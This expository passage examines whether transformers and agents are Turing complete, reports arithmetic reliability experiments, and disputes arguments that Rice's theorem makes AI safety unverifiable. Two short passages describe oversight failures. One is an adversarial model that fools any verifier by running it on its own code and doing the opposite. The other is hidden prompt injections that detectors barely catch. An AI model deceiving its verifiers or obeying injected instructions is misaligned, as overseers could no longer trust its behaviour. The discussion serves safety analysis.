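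Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, even if it can process unlimited text and write unlimited intermediate steps. It can't even evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. They studied transformers that encode positions as rotation angles, a common method. With fixed precision, the angles eventually repeat, and some tokens' attention weights become so small that they are rounded to zero.

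This doesn't contradict Li and Wang's theorem, which is about a different system. Li and Wang allow the positional encoding to change as the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues keep it fixed. By Cui and colleagues' standard, Li and Wang's result describes a family of models.

Qiao and colleagues also considered unlimited precision. In their model, attention spreads its shares over all the tokens, so each token matters less as the text gets longer. If a transformer has L layers and the input has n tokens, changing one token other than the last can change the output scores by at most

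C (ln n)^(L − 1) / n,

where C depends on the transformer but not on the input. This limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. Yet changing one digit in a long sum changes the answer. A transformer that must always prefer the correct token by some fixed margin will therefore fail on long enough inputs. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the attention scores by log n, which lets attention stay concentrated on a few tokens. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete if it doesn't have to keep a fixed margin.

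An agent, in their terminology, runs transformers in a loop with a memory and simple tools. They proved that for every Turing machine there is an agent that simulates it, even with transformers of fixed precision. The table compares these results. "Some" means suitable weights exist, and "every" means the result holds for all weights.

| Result | Weights | Finding | What can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
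| Pérez and colleagues | some | Turing complete | window and precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, single pass | every | no more than shallow circuits | window and precision |
| Schuurmans | trained | simulates a universal machine | external memory |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | trained | simulates a universal machine | row of symbols outside the model |
| Qiu and colleagues | one chosen set | computes any computable function, given the right prompt | window and precision |
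| Li and Wang | some | Turing complete | window |
| Jiang and colleagues | some | Turing complete with suitable positional information | window and precision |
| Cui and colleagues, with summaries | every | finite-state machine | nothing |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | every | not Turing complete at fixed precision | window |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | some | Turing complete | external memory |

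### What training finds and how reliably it runs

Li and Wang suggest that a single transformer of fixed size could in principle have "a form of general reasoning ability", because it could carry out a universal search method devised by Leonid Levin. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. For any problem whose answers are easy to check, it is as fast as the best program for that problem, apart from a constant factor. But this factor roughly doubles with each additional bit in the best program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, it is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the search would never finish in practice, and a useful reasoner has to find good answers without searching this way.

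One theorem by Qiao and colleagues is about training itself. Suppose training involves randomness that spreads the possible weights smoothly rather than favouring a few exact values, and only a limited number of chains of thought count as correct for each input. Then the probability that a trained transformer does arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length is zero, even with unlimited precision. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a model that worked perfectly on sums of up to a million digits but failed on longer ones would count as a failure.

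A system also needs to carry out its steps reliably, which a Turing machine does by definition. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.999 and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. To complete a million steps without an error 90% of the time, it must average no more than about one error per 10 million steps.

Qiao and colleagues tested reliability on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations each. They compared three language models working alone with the same models working as agents. In each round, the agent's model chose an operation and calculated its result, and simple tools copied the numbers in and out of memory without doing any arithmetic. At 30 operations, the agents scored 23, 18 and 35 percentage points higher than the models alone. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better, or did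 worse, because they had more chances to make a mistake.

One of the models, GLM4.5-air, answered 73% of the expressions correctly alone and 83% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but other errors, such as badly formatted or unfinished replies, rose from 11 to 90. The agent design is Turing complete given suitable weights and enough memory, yet this agent still got 216 expressions wrong, none of which had more than 30 operations. None of the three models is among the strongest available now, so the scores don't indicate what current systems can do, but they do show that some models can gain more than others from the same Turing complete arrangement.

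Cui and colleagues conclude that researchers should make claims about resources and learning as well as completeness, because completeness doesn't determine whether a model can learn a solution, generalise it or use it robustly. Upper bounds on what a model can compute are more useful. If a task needs a longer chain of operations than one pass allows, no training will enable the model to do it in one pass, so its designers should let it write intermediate steps or use a tool.

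### Rice's theorem and the safety of AI systems

Some researchers argue that if an AI system is Turing complete, nobody can verify that it is safe. They rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

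The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose we call a program safe if it never prints the word "launch".

1. Assume that a checker correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input w. Write a program P that ignores its own input, simulates T on w without printing anything, and prints "launch" if the simulation halts.
3. P is unsafe if T halts on w, and safe if it does not.
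4. By running the checker on P, we could therefore find out whether T halts on w. No Turing machine can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It argues that no verifier can be right about every AI model, even when given the model's code and a program that judges whether the model's outputs are acceptable. It also describes an adversarial model that would fool any supposed verifier. Such a model could run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

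*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that every non-trivial alignment property of a Turing complete general AI system is undecidable. The paper acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states, but argues that safety depends on what a system does and not on its code.

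The reply is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove things about particular programs. For example, we can prove from the table of Eliasmith's adding machine that it halts for any two numbers above zero, although no method can settle such questions for every Turing machine. Engineers who build an AI system need a proof only about that system, and they can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

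A checker can also be useful without being able to decide every case. It might approve only programs that come with a proof of safety it can verify. If its rules of proof are sound, it would never approve an unsafe program. It would reject some safe programs, which Rice's theorem implies is unavoidable, but that may be acceptable for a dangerous technology.

Restricting the design helps only if the restriction suits the property. A language with only bounded loops guarantees that every program halts, but no algorithm can decide, for every program in it, whether the program ever prints "launch". We can write a program in this language that takes a number n, simulates a Turing machine T on input w for n steps, and prints "launch" if T has halted by then. This program prints "launch" for some n if and only if T eventually halts on w. We could instead make every output pass through a final step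 that deletes the word "launch". The system would then be safe in this narrow sense, even if the rest of it were Turing complete.

Turing completeness can make it easy to determine whether an AI system is safe, in the sense that no prompt makes it print "launch". If a system can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, like the transformer that Qiu and colleagues constructed, then some prompt makes it print "launch", and the system is provably unsafe. No general method can decide which prompts have this effect, but we don't need one to prove that the system is unsafe.

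*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also appeals to Gödel's theorem. It argues that because any formal framework strong enough to reason about such a system contains arithmetic, a system could be safe even though the framework couldn't prove it. This is possible, but the theorem doesn't show that it is true of any particular AI system, or that engineers couldn't choose another design whose safety they can prove.

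Rice's theorem doesn't cover a model with a fixed context window. One pass always ends, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so in principle someone could test them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of just 1,000 tokens. The obstacle to checking such a model is the amount of computation required, which undecidability doesn't measure.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the undecidability results more cautiously. It accepts that the results don't make every restricted system or alignment property hard to verify, but argues that they limit the prospects for a general procedure that could certify alignment in open-ended use. This is a fair reading of the theorems. The paper adds that even when a property can be checked in principle, checking it often takes too much computation.

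The paper also describes two difficulties that don't depend on Rice's theorem. One is that people can monitor a system while it runs instead of verifying it beforehand, but they may miss instructions that attackers hide in the material an AI agent reads. The paper cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who found that programs for detecting such attacks did little better than chance when the attacks manipulated the context. They argued that fixed rules either let these attacks through or block legitimate requests. The other difficulty is deciding what to verify. Nobody has defined "acts as people intend" as exactly as one can define "never prints the word launch". Written principles and examples of preferred behaviour only approximate what people intend, so a system could provably satisfy them and still do something its designers didn't want.
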